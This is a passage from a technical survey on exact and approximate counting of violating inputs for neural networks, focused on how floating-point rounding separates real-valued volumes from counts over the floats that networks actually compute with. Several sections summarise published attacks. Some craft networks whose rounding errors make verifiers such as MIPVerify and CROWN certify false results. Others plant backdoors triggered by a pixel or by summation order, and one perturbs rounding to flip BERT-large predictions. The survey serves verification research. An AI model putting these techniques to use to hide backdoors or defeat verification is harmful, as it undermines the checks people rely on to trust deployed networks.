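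For the 119 regions that VerQ2 solved exactly, Provero ran for the full 30 minutes and ended with ranges that averaged 0.00195 in width. That is 1/512, the width after nine halvings, and a tenth halving would have been enough for it to stop. Provero may have reached this width long before the time limit, so the times in the table probably overstate how long it needs for a useful answer. But even a range this narrow can't distinguish a region with 374 violating inputs from one with none, and the range is correct only with high probability.

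For the other 41 regions, VerQ2's upper bound on R was on average 0.056 higher than Provero's. This is more than the 0.05 difference in average R between the two Parkinson's networks compared earlier, although Downing and colleagues describe VerQ2's bound as "not much higher". Although only VerQ2's bounds are certain, Provero's would often be more useful in these cases for choosing between two networks.

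As with binarised networks, the counts apply only to the converted networks, not to the full-precision ones that Downing and colleagues trained. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that robustness doesn't steadily rise or fall with the number of bits, so a count at one precision can't be assumed to hold at another. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) computes a set that contains every input on which the fixed-point and original networks disagree, and uses it to correct predictions while the network is running. The two networks' counts would differ by at most the size of such a set.

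### Work since VerQ2

As of October 2026, VerQ2 seems to have no direct successor. Newer work on fixed-point networks, such as *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), still addresses yes/no questions. Downing lists symbolic execution and model counting as current research methods, along with directed sampling and coverage-guided fuzzing, which both search for failures by running the network.

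General counting tools have improved, though. *CSB* (Shaw and Meel, 2026) presents a counter for bit-vector formulas, whose variables are binary numbers of a fixed length. Such formulas are a natural way to describe fixed-point arithmetic, because rounding only requires dropping some digits and sometimes adding 1. The tool, csb, bit-blasts the formula into a Boolean one and passes that to a Boolean counter. csb defines every helper variable completely and also supports projected counting.

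csb gave exact counts for 640 of 661 problems from areas such as cryptography and software verification. An earlier tool, SMTApproxMC, solved 111, even though it only estimates the count. This weakens the case for VerQ2's choice of linear constraints over bits, especially as two of the three specialised counters for such constraints failed at the leaves and VerQ2 doesn't use the third there.

It is still unclear whether csb could count the violating inputs of a network. Multiplying two w-bit numbers produces w² intermediate bits, which the circuit must add up. Even the small Parkinson's network, with two layers of 15 neurons, has 585 weights. Much of this work could in principle be avoided because the weights are known constants. But csb switches off its solver's simplifications for known bits, since they might change the count, and relies on a separate preprocessor to shrink the formula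 afterwards.

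## Why a volume over the reals is not a count of floating-point inputs

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, where counting is much harder than in fixed-point arithmetic. Computing the violating volume under real semantics is easier, but the result can differ from the share of floating-point inputs that fail, for two independent reasons. Rounding can change what the network does on an input, and floating-point numbers (floats) are unevenly spaced, so regions of equal volume can contain different numbers of them.

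### How rounding changes the output

In the running example, the input x1 = 0.75 and x2 = 0.25 + 3/2²⁴ (about 0.25000018) consists of two 32-bit floats. In exact arithmetic, h1 is 3/2²⁴ and h2 is 1/2 − 3/2²⁴, so y is exactly 1/2. This input does not violate the property, because a violation requires y to exceed 1/2.

A program that computes the first neuron's sum as (x1 + x2) − 1 gets a different result. The exact value of x1 + x2 is 1 + 3/2²⁴, but just above 1 the floats are 2/2²⁴ apart, so this value lies halfway between two of them. The standard rule for ties rounds it up here, to 1 + 4/2²⁴. The remaining steps are exact, and the program returns 1/2 + 1/2²⁴, which is a violation.

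A program that computes (x1 − 1) + x2 makes no rounding error on this input and returns exactly 1/2. Whether the input violates the property therefore depends on the order of addition, which the mathematical definition of the network does not specify. Rounding can also hide a violation. For x1 = 1/2 + 1/2²⁴ and x2 = 3/2²⁶, the exact output is slightly above 1/2, but both programs return 1/2.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such inputs systematically. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that in principle always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Their attack has three steps:

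1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove that the network is robust around it.
2. Find the input in the region that comes closest to changing the predicted class.
3. Add random changes of about 0.0000002 to parts of this input until the running program predicts a different class.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five standard implementations of the same network operation, and found a violating input in 82 of the 320 cases. Handwritten digits accounted for 16 of these, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, for the other 66. A fast implementation with larger rounding errors produced 32 of the 82. Because they placed the images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, these figures don't indicate how often an ordinary proof fails.

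The effect can be much larger if an attacker designs the network. In 64-bit arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ comes to 0 because 2020 is too small to change a number as large as 10²⁰, but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 comes to 2020. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) exploits this with a small network in which one neuron adds 1 to two huge numbers that cancel out. The running network adds the 1 last and so keeps it, but the solver inside MIPVerify loses it.

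The network divides its input range between two classes, but when the 1 is lost, the whole range appears to belong to one. Zombori and colleagues ran MIPVerify on 8,500 settings of the network with each of three solvers, and it reported no violations, although all of these networks had violating inputs. They then attached a network of this kind to a digit classifier as a backdoor that is activated by a slightly bright pixel in the top left corner.

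The rounding error in this attack occurs in the verifier, so a volume computed with exact fractions would have been right. But Zombori and colleagues conjecture that an attacker could exploit any fixed order of addition. If the network itself rounded away the 1 when it ran, the exact volume would be wrong.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes later work by Szász and colleagues, in which a change in summation order or numerical precision, rather than the input, activates a backdoor. The same weights then behave differently on two machines, and a real-valued volume can match at most one of them. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) summarises Szász and colleagues as arguing that a method that is sound for the real-valued network is not automatically sound for the deployed one.

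Murray also tested whether exact arithmetic in the tool is enough. The tool has a formal correctness proof and computes with fractions, so only the network's own rounding can make it wrong. It calculates how fast the outputs can change as the input changes, and certifies an input if the predicted class has a large enough lead. This method usually overestimates the danger, so one might expect it to leave room for rounding.

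For three ordinary 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only for tiny regions, with radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search of ordinary 8-bit images found none. Murray then added 1,000,000 to each neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and cancelled the addition in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but makes the rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic about a million times larger.

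The altered network was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% for the original. The tool still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of these certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for a network that classifies clothing and 370 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Rounding may well be harmless in a normally trained network, but a real-valued analysis can't show this, because it gives nearly the same result for both versions.

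### How floats crowd towards zero

Even if rounding never changed an output, a count of floats would differ from a volume. The 32-bit format has 2²³ numbers (about 8.4 million) above 1/2 and up to 1, just as many between 1/4 and 1/2, and just as many again between 1/8 and 1/4. This continues down to 1/2¹²⁶, and one last group of the same size covers the remaining distance to zero. These 127 groups contain slightly over a billion numbers between 0 and 1.

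| Range | Share of length | Share of 32-bit floats |
|---|---|---|
| above 1/2 | 50% | 0.79% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 25% | 0.79% |
| below 1/2²⁰ (about a millionth) | 0.0001% | 84% |

In the running example, every violating input has x1 above 1/2. Only one float in 127 is that large, so at most 0.79% of representable pairs violate the property, although the violating region covers 31.25% of the area. The actual share is about 0.78%, close to the maximum because x2 is tiny in most pairs, which makes y almost equal to x1. R is 0.69 when measured by area and 0.992 when measured by counting float pairs.

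The count also depends on how the input is encoded. Suppose the same network receives u = 1 − x1 instead of x1, as if it were reading a photographic negative. Its neurons become

h1 = ReLU(x2 − u)

h2 = ReLU(1 − u − x2)

The output for each physical situation and the violating area are unchanged. But the violating inputs now lie where u is small, so about 99.2% of representable pairs violate the property. R computed by counting falls from 0.992 to 0.008, even though the change does not affect the network's reliability.

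A count of all floats still matters for a claim that no violating input exists, or for estimating how long an exhaustive test would take. But most of the floats it counts are below a millionth, so a user worried about noise or ordinary variation would usually want a volume, a probability under a realistic distribution, or a count of the inputs the device can actually receive.

### Correcting for the spacing

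One solution is to weight each float by the length of the interval of real numbers that round to it. This interval is 1/2²⁴ long between 1/2 and 1, half as long between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on towards zero, so the weights cancel out the crowding of floats near zero. For a pair of floats, the weight is the product of the two lengths, which is the area of the rectangle of real points that round to that pair. The weighted share of violating inputs is the probability of a violation when a real point is picked uniformly at random and rounded to the nearest representable input.

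In the running example, the weighted share is within a millionth of 31.25% if the outputs are exact. Only rectangles that the boundary of the violating region cuts through can cause a difference, and none of them is more than 1/2²⁴ wide. The weights are also simple enough for a counting tool to use, since they depend almost entirely on a float's exponent. (A power of two gets a slightly smaller weight than its neighbours above, because the numbers below it are closer together.)

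The alternative is to count only values that occur in practice. A pixel in an 8-bit image has brightness k/255, where k is a whole number from 0 to 255, so it uses only 256 of the billion available floats. If both inputs of the running example are such pixels, there are 65,536 possible inputs. All 16,384 inputs with x1 of at least 192/255 are violating, as are 4,160 with a smaller x1. The total of 20,544 is 31.35% of the inputs, very close to the area.

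Rounding can't change this count. The exact outputs are all multiples of 1/255, and the threshold of 1/2 lies midway between 127/255 and 128/255, so every output is at least about 0.002 away from it. The rounding errors in this network are thousands of times smaller than that.

Jia and Rinard suggest building a network in which this always works. If all weights are multiples of one fixed step and all activations are multiples of another, each exact sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. If this product is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. Such a network is essentially a fixed-point network that runs on floating-point hardware.

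Restricting the inputs alone does not guarantee this. The false certificates for Murray's altered networks all involve ordinary 8-bit images, because the large numbers inside those networks create large errors whatever the inputs are. Some inputs also have no natural grid, such as those in HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset Murray mentions that has 28 continuous measurements per example.

### Bracketing the effect of rounding

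Once the floats have appropriate weights, the remaining difference comes from rounding, and two volumes can put limits on it. Let y be the exact output for an input and ŷ the output that the program computes. Suppose someone has proved that they never differ by more than e anywhere in the region. Then for any threshold t:

- If y > t + e, then ŷ > t.
- If ŷ > t, then y > t − e.

The program's violating inputs therefore include all inputs with y > t + e, and they all satisfy y > t − e. If V(t) is the share of the region's volume in which y exceeds t, this gives

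V(t + e) ≤ weighted share of violating floats ≤ V(t − e).

This holds exactly only if e also covers the change in y from rounding a real input to the nearest float. Both bounds are volumes for the network evaluated in real arithmetic, so existing tools can compute them by running the same analysis twice with slightly different thresholds. For a classifier, the correct class's score minus the highest other score replaces y, and e bounds the error in this difference.

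For thresholds between 0 and 1, the violating area in the running example is

V(t) = (1 − t)²/2 + (1 − t)(1 + t)/4.

The first term is the combined area of the two triangles and the second is the area of the quadrilateral. V has slope −3/4 at t = 1/2, so a small error e in t changes the area by about 0.75e in either direction.

In 32-bit arithmetic, three additions in this network can introduce an error, each of at most 1/2²⁴. Rounding the inputs contributes at most another 1/2²⁴, so e is at most 4/2²⁴, or about 0.00000024. The table shows the limits for this value and for two larger ones:

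| e | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000024 | 31.24998% | 31.25002% |
| 0.01 | 30.50% | 32.00% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 39% |

With 32-bit rounding, the uncertainty is far smaller than the error of most volume estimates. PolyVest, for instance, was off by 7% on the 40-dimensional cube. Rounding is not a serious objection to using a volume when the violation rate is this large and someone has proved that e is small.

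The width of the bracket depends on the slope as well as on e. The slope reflects how much of the region has outputs close to the threshold. If a large part of the region does, the bracket will be wide even if the network's rounding errors are small.

### Why a claim of zero is different

An error of 0.00002 percentage points hardly matters for a violation rate of 31.25%, but a single violating float disproves a claim that no float violates the property. Suppose the region in the running example is restricted to x1 between 0 and 3/4 and x2 between 1/4 and 3/4. In exact arithmetic, y never exceeds 1/2 there. An ordinary verifier can prove this, and R over the reals is exactly 1.

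The program that computes (x1 + x2) − 1 nevertheless violates the property on 2,097,152 inputs in this region, including the pair from the beginning of this section. All of them have x1 = 3/4. They make up about one in 6.4 billion of the region's representable inputs, so random testing would probably miss them.

The bracket is consistent with this. Its lower limit is 0 and its upper limit is tiny but positive, so it can't rule out violations. To prove that the program has no violations, a verifier must show that no real input in the region has y > t − e. This is an ordinary yes/no question with a stricter threshold. In the example, the proof fails for every positive e because y reaches 1/2 within the region.

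Showing only that the volume is zero is weaker still, because a set with zero volume can still contain floats. Suppose the property requires y to stay below 1 on the full unit square. In exact arithmetic, it fails only on the edge where x1 = 1. This edge has zero area but contains more than a billion representable inputs. A tool that ignores boundaries when adding up volumes would miss them all and report a violation rate of 0.

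Jia and Rinard constructed a network around this weakness. In exact arithmetic, the sum at its last hidden neuron is never above 0, so the neuron never turns on. The competing class has a constant score of 0.0000001. CROWN, a verifier that computes bounds on the outputs instead of solving the problem exactly, proved that the prediction never changes. But rounding errors pushed the neuron above 0.0000001 in all five implementations and changed the predicted class.

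A safety margin for rounding errors has to come from a proven limit on the errors of the particular network. Jia and Rinard warn that a small margin chosen in advance, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, guarantees nothing. An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors larger than any such margin.

### Proving a limit on the rounding error

Murray derives such a limit layer by layer. In 32-bit arithmetic, a basic operation changes its result by at most a fraction u = 1/2²⁴, apart from an even smaller allowance for results very close to zero. If D is the largest possible error in the values entering a layer, the error in the values leaving it is at most

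αD + β.

The factor α is the most that the layer's weights can amplify an error, with a small correction for rounding. The term β covers the new rounding errors in the layer, which grow with the size of the values and the number of terms in each sum. The method also checks that no value can exceed the largest number in the format, because the rounding error bounds hold only then.

In the running example over the full unit square, D starts at 0 because the inputs are exact floats. The first layer adds an error of at most 9.5u. The output layer scales this to 13.4u and adds about 13.2u of its own, for a total of 26.6u, or 0.0000016. This is about nine times the limit of 3u found by following the three additions by hand, because a general method has to assume that the worst cases in every layer coincide.

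Murray's tool then subtracts two such limits from the lead of the predicted class, one for the original input and one for all inputs near it. It also subtracts the largest change that the input's movement could cause. If the lead is still positive, every float in the region gets the same class. The table shows the cost as the share of test inputs that the tool can certify:

| Task | Real arithmetic | With proven rounding limits | With measurements |
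|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

For the last column, the tool runs the network a second time in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the error in the 32-bit values at the original input and the size of the values in each layer. It combines these measurements with proven limits on the 64-bit errors, so the result is still sound. The tool takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation for each network that takes from a few seconds to about three minutes.

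The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its images have more pixels, which gives the input vector a much larger norm relative to the radius. The size of the network is not the cause, since the network for 62 classes of characters has the same architecture and loses little. On average, the allowance for rounding is 1.09 times the allowance for moving the input. An error limit of this size would make a volume bracket wide, even though the actual rounding errors are probably much smaller.

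Murray compared the tool with ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding. ERAN's version for 32-bit networks proved almost nothing on four of the five image tasks, so Murray added a more generous configuration that underestimates the rounding errors. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that this configuration found both robust and correctly classified fell from 41.26% in real arithmetic to 3.00% once rounding was included. For Murray's tool, the share fell from 35.95% to 27.52% with measurements.

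Both tools work without loss in 64-bit arithmetic but certify nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Large networks often use 16-bit numbers, where rounding matters most and proven limits of this kind are weakest.

Depth also makes rounding error harder to bound. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, calculate limits on rounding error for large networks, including a language model with 8 billion parameters, to check whether an outside provider has run a network correctly. They calculate a separate limit for each operation because they consider it impractical to carry worst-case limits through a deep network. The differences they measured between graphics processors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

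They also tested what errors within the theoretical limits could do. For the language model BERT-large, an attacker who could choose the error in every operation changed the prediction to a target class in 15% to 59% of attempts, depending on how far the target was behind the original prediction. A bracket based on worst-case errors would therefore be of little use for such a network. The attack never succeeded when errors stayed within the measured limits, but these limits come from 50 sample inputs for each model and can't be used to prove anything about a whole region.

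A compromise is to treat individual rounding errors as random. The limit on the total error in a sum of k terms then grows roughly with the square root of k instead of k, and it holds with a probability of at least 99.93% for each sum. The attack on BERT-large also failed every time under these limits. A volume bracket built this way would have a probabilistic guarantee instead of a sound one, and that guarantee would have to account for the probability that the limit fails in each of the sums.

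A proven limit applies only to the arithmetic it assumes. Murray's limits hold for every order of summation, but not for operations that a processor merges or computes in a special way. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to a faster convolution algorithm can invalidate a proof that accounted for rounding in the ordinary algorithm. They recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover.

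TorchLean, a system by George and colleagues, makes these assumptions explicit. It stores one definition of a network in the theorem prover Lean and can interpret it over real numbers, 32-bit floats or intervals. This removes the risk of analysing a slightly different network from the one that runs, although TorchLean does not verify fast graphics-processor routines, which it treats as external. Software verifiers that model every bit don't need an error limit, but they have to reason about floating-point operations directly.

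## Counting solutions of floating-point constraints

A bit-exact count is the number of floating-point inputs on which the program, with all its rounding, breaks the property. A formula gives this count only if it encodes every rounding step. The usual encoding method is bit-blasting, as for fixed-point numbers, but floats need larger circuits because the binary point can be in a different place in each number.

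### One addition as a circuit

A 32-bit float has a sign bit, 8 bits for the exponent and 23 bits for the fraction. Most floats also have a leading 1 that the computer doesn't store. The leading 1 and the fraction form a 24-digit binary number called the significand, and the exponent determines the power of two that multiplies it.

Brain, Schanda and Sun (2019) describe the classical circuit in *Building Better Bit-Blasting for Floating-Point Problems*. The circuit unpacks two floats into these parts, performs the operation, rounds the result and packs it again. One example is the addition of x1 = 0.75 and x2 = 0.25 + 3/2²⁴ from the previous section. As fractions with 24-bit numerators, x1 is 12,582,912/2²⁴ and x2 is 8,388,614/2²⁵.

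1. Compare the exponents. The exponent of x1 is larger by one.
2. Shift the significand of x2 one place to the right, from 8,388,614 to 4,194,307, so that both numbers are in units of 1/2²⁴.
3. Add the significands, which gives 16,777,219.
4. Normalise. This sum has 25 binary digits, one too many, so the circuit shifts it right by one place, to 8,388,609.5, and raises the exponent by one.
5. Round. The value is exactly halfway between two whole numbers, and the standard rule picks the even one, 8,388,610.

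The result is 8,388,610/2²³, or 1 + 4/2²⁴, which is the rounded value that caused the violation. To round correctly, the circuit keeps the first discarded digit and one extra bit that records whether any later digit was a 1.

The program then subtracts 1, whose significand is 8,388,608. The difference between the significands is 2, so the leading 1 is now 22 places too far to the right. The circuit has to find it, shift the number left by 22 places and lower the exponent by 22. Brain and colleagues note that such cancellation is rare but disproportionately affects the circuit's design.

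Besides ordinary numbers, the format also contains zeros, infinities, very small numbers without a leading 1, and "not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0. With five kinds of value for each of the two inputs and five ways of rounding, a single addition has 125 combinations of cases. The format has a positive and a negative zero, which are equal but have different bits, so a count of the bit patterns for values from 0 to 1 includes zero twice.

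Multiplication is simpler than addition because the circuit adds the exponents, multiplies the significands and shifts the result by at most one place. *Quantum circuits for floating-point arithmetic* (2018) finds that the extra resources needed over fixed-point arithmetic are much greater for addition than for multiplication.

### From one addition to a layer

Shifting alone adds roughly 270 helper variables and 1,080 clauses to the formula for each addition, which needs one shifter before the sum and another after it. A shifter can move 27 bits (the significand and three extra bits for rounding) by any distance up to 31 places in five stages. Each stage either shifts the bits by a fixed distance (16, 8, 4, 2 or 1 places) or leaves them unchanged. This requires one choice per bit at each stage, or 135 choices per shifter, and each choice takes one helper variable and four clauses.

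The first layer of the smaller Parkinson's network has 22 inputs and 15 neurons, so it needs 330 multiplications and 330 additions. The shifters for these operations need about 89,000 helper variables and 356,000 clauses. In a fixed-point network, shifting needs no helper variables or clauses, because the length of each shift is known in advance and the encoder only has to relabel the digits.

In *An efficient constraint based framework for handling floating point SMT problems*, Zitoun, Michel and colleagues (2020) say that the size of a bit-blasted formula is proportional to the number of operations and the width of the number format. Better encodings make the formula somewhat smaller. For example, Brain and colleagues keep numbers unpacked between operations, which saves work in a long sum like the one a neuron computes.

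The program checker CBMC can also start with simplified versions of the operations and refine them if necessary. This works well for yes/no questions, because a simplified formula may be enough to answer them. For counting, a simplification that leaves out some of the program's behaviour gives a lower bound, and one that adds behaviour gives an upper bound. An exact count generally needs the full formula.

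Size is only part of the problem. NPAQ's formulas for binarised networks had up to 3.5 million variables, and its counter solved most of the formulas.

### Why shifts and rounding are hard to reason about

A solver tries a value for one bit and derives what follows for the others. In a floating-point sum, a digit of an input can take any of more than 20 positions, depending on the exponents. Until the solver has fixed the exponents, it can derive almost nothing about the result from that digit. Rounding depends on all the discarded digits, and rounding up can change every digit of the significand and the exponent. Because the order of addition affects the result, a solver can't freely reorder or combine the terms of a neuron's sum.

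Exact counters save time when a formula splits into parts that share no variables, because they can count the solutions of each part and multiply the counts. Such splits should be rare in floating-point formulas, because shifters connect nearly every digit to the exponents.

Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, study formulas that have a solution only if a + b and b + a can give different floating-point results. These formulas have no solution. They prove that the formulas have a large pathwidth, which roughly measures how much of a formula a program must track at once as it works from one end to the other. The formulas still have short proofs that no solution exists, and an idealised solver can find them. A counter can use such a proof only when the count is zero. Otherwise it must account for every solution, and a large pathwidth rules out one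 of the standard ways to do this efficiently.

The methods for polytopes don't work for floating-point constraints either. In the running example, if x1 = 3/4 and the program computes (x1 + x2) − 1, every eighth float x2 between 1/4 and 1/2 violates the property, and the seven floats between one violation and the next are safe. The violating inputs all turn both neurons on, but a polytope that contains two of them also contains the safe inputs between them.

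VerQ2 handled such gaps with the whole-number constraint 16n − 8 ≤ e < 16n + 8. For floats, the fixed step of 16 becomes a power of two that depends on the size of e, so the constraint is no longer linear. Fixing all the exponents would make it linear again, but each combination of exponents would need its own system of constraints. Floats between 0 and 1 fall into 127 groups, with even spacing within each group, so two inputs have 16,129 combinations and 22 inputs have about 2 × 10⁴⁶, before any neuron's arithmetic is included.

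### QuantifyML

QuantifyML, a tool by Usman and colleagues, translates a model into a C program, which CBMC turns into bit-vector equations and then into clauses. A projected counter counts the solutions over the model's inputs, either exactly (ProjMC) or approximately (ApproxMC). If the correct answer can also be written as a formula, the tool can count right and wrong predictions over all possible inputs.

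The first experiment did this for graphs with four nodes. Each input has 16 bits, which record which nodes have arrows to which, and the model predicts whether the graph has a certain property. One such property is being a non-strict order, meaning the arrows behave like "less than or equal to". The table compares results on test data with exact counts over all inputs. Precision is the share of "yes" predictions that are correct.

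| Model and property | Accuracy, test data | Precision, test data | Accuracy, all inputs | Precision, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, non-strict order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| Decision tree, preorder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Neural network, non-strict order | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Neural network, strict order | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The precision is low mainly because these properties are rare. Only 219 of the 65,536 possible graphs are non-strict orders. The decision tree accepts all of them, but its precision implies that it also accepts about 1,830 other graphs. Those are 2.8% of the graphs it should reject, but they outnumber the non-strict orders by about eight to one.

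The published scores for non-strict orders are consistent with a test set of 44 graphs, of which 21 are not orders. If those 21 were selected at random, a model that wrongly accepts 2.8% of non-orders would have a 55% chance of classifying them all correctly. A larger test set with realistic proportions of orders and non-orders would have exposed the problem without symbolic counting.

Usman and colleagues couldn't analyse neural networks with more than 16 input features in this study, because both counters timed out on larger ones. With 16 binary features, running the network on all 65,536 inputs would take a fraction of a second and give the same counts. Even five-node graphs have only about 34 million possible inputs.

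The image experiment used a decision tree trained on handwritten digits. A decision tree only compares pixels with thresholds, so it avoids the long rounded sums of a neural network. The pixel values seem to be whole numbers. Changing each pixel by at most 1 gives 3.32 × 10²⁷⁰ images around the example of the digit 0, or 2⁵⁸⁸ × 3¹⁹⁶. This fits an image in which 588 pixels are at an end of the brightness scale and have two possible values each, while the other 196 have three.

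For the ten images tested, the share of nearby images classified correctly ranged from 25% to 99.99%. Most of these results agree with random sampling, but for the digit 4 the count gives 99.99%, while only 63.58% of 10,000 random samples were correct, a gap too large to be due to chance. ApproxMC's usual tolerance would allow an error of this size, but the paper doesn't state which counter produced these figures.

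The third experiment did count inputs of a neural network. It used a small network with four layers, trained to imitate one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, and tested nine safety properties with ApproxMC. Here are five of the results:

| Property | Violations in test data | Share of inputs that satisfy the property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 228 | 73.56% |
| 2 | no test inputs in the region | 32.94% |
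| 4 | no test inputs in the region | 0% |
| 5 | 1 of 4,063 | 100% |
| 8 | 0 of 1 | 95.31% |

The paper doesn't specify the number format, but the input values were probably 64-bit numbers. The region for property 1 contains about 3.4 × 10⁹⁴ inputs, and the five input values of an ACAS Xu network would have only 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ combinations if they were 32-bit numbers. If the values were floating-point numbers, the percentages give far too much weight to values near zero. Whatever the format, the test inputs must be distributed very differently from the counted ones, since 228 random inputs from a region with a violation rate of 26% would almost certainly include a violation.

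The result for property 5 is harder to accept, because the tool found no violating input anywhere in the region even though the test data contains one. ApproxMC's tolerance can't explain this, since ApproxMC returns zero only if the solver has proved that there are no solutions. The formula probably differed from the tested network in some way, such as its arithmetic or the exact limits of the region.

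QuantifyML could not handle a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. Usman and colleagues changed the weights from floats to integers and also fixed 10% of the pixels. Fixing the pixels removed about half of the variables and clauses, but the counters still couldn't finish in a reasonable time.

### General-purpose counters

Some counters accept floating-point formulas directly. One is SearchMC, which Kim and McCamant present in *Bit-Vector Model Counting using Statistical Estimation* (2017). They believe it was the first tool to count floating-point solutions as individual bit patterns. Like ApproxMC, it adds random parity constraints, but it uses the result of each query to choose the next one.

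SearchMC keeps 500 guesses for the count. In each round, it adds some parity constraints and lists the remaining solutions, up to a limit. If eight solutions remain after seven constraints, guesses near 8 × 2⁷ = 1,024 become more likely, while guesses near 100 become very unlikely because a count of 100 would leave fewer than one solution on average. The tool stops once the plausible guesses are close enough together.

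On 106 Boolean problems, SearchMC needed an average of 29 solver queries, compared with 1,257 for a projected version of ApproxMC. This is a big advantage when each query is slow, as with floating-point formulas. SearchMC's estimates have no proven guarantee, but a variant with one needs about 80 queries.

The floating-point test concerned a privacy method that adds random noise to a published number, such as how many patients have a disease. Suppose an attacker knows that the true number is 10 or 11. If a published value can arise from 10 but not from 11 because of rounding, it reveals that the true number is 10. Kim and McCamant counted the values that can arise from 10 and those that can arise from both.

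In the largest test, there were 2,047 possible values for 10, and only 12 of them could also arise from 11. The first count took 32 minutes and the second 109 minutes. The numbers in this test had 19-bit significands, five bits shorter than those in the 32-bit format, and the program's main calculation was one logarithm. The times rose steeply with the size of the format; with 9-bit significands, the first count took under two minutes. The study did not include a neural network, which would need many more operations.

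*Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (Shaw and Meel, 2025) describes a newer counter called pact. It accepts formulas that mix discrete and continuous variables, and these can include floats, but it can only count solutions projected onto bit-vectors. Pact could still count a network's floating-point inputs if the formula represented each one by its 32 bits.

The benchmarks covered six logics (combinations of variable types and operations), four of which include floating-point arithmetic. The table compares how many problems pact and an earlier tool by Chistikov and colleagues solved within an hour.

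| Logic | Formula contents | Problems | pact | Earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QF_BVFP | bit-vectors and floats | 129 | 117 | 71 |
| QF_BVFPLRA | the same, with linear real arithmetic | 46 | 30 | 0 |
| QF_ABVFP | bit-vectors, floats and arrays | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| QF_ABVFPLRA | all of these | 19 | 1 | 0 |

This adds up to 155 of 207 floating-point problems, or 75%. Over all six logics, pact solved 456 of 3,119 problems, so its success rate was much higher with floats than without them. This doesn't show that floats are easy, because Shaw and Meel kept only problems for which a solver could find a solution within five seconds, and the floating-point problems that passed this filter may contain few arithmetic operations. Shaw and Meel report no results for neural networks.

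pact was also more accurate than its guarantee requires. On 64 problems with known counts, the average error was 3% and the largest was 26%, whereas the guarantee allowed a factor of 1.8. But at these settings, one estimate takes several thousand solver queries unless the count is very small. For a network, each query would contain the whole floating-point computation and some parity constraints. How well solvers can answer even one question about such a computation is therefore a good indication of whether counting is feasible.

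### The yes/no question as a yardstick

Manino, Farias and colleagues tested this in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. One of their examples is the activation function SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which sometimes decreases in 32-bit arithmetic as x increases. At x = 15 it gives 15/16 = 0.9375, but three floats higher, at about 15.0000029, it gives about 0.9374999.

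The drop comes from rounding the denominator. Let u = 1/2²⁰, the spacing of floats just above 15. The second input is 15 + 3u, so the exact denominator is 16 + 3u. Above 16, floats are 2u apart, so the computer rounds this value up to 16 + 4u. The denominator has grown by a larger proportion than the numerator, so the quotient falls slightly below 0.9375.

Manino and colleagues built a benchmark of 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program to decide whether any input violates a given property. They already knew the correct answer for each program, in some cases because they had run a function on every 32-bit input.

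| Verifier | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

CBMC, which QuantifyML uses to produce its formulas, gave the most correct answers and also the most incorrect ones. In all 121 incorrect cases, it reported a violation that doesn't exist. A user can detect one false violation by running the program, but false violations would inflate a count, and nobody could check trillions of them one by one. Many of the errors involved mathematical functions such as exponentials, and giving CBMC the source code of these functions removed most of these errors. But 24 of the 121 errors involved ReLU networks.

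Success rates fell quickly as the programs grew. On average, a verifier correctly answered 42% of the questions about single layers, but fewer than 10% in each category of complete networks. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems about one type of network, and ten of those 16 involved networks with only four neurons per layer. For networks trained by reinforcement learning, with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, CBMC solved 80 of 296 problems and the other seven verifiers solved none.

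Progress has been uneven. The 2024 version of ESBMC gave 162 correct answers, the 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten incorrect ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no incorrect ones.

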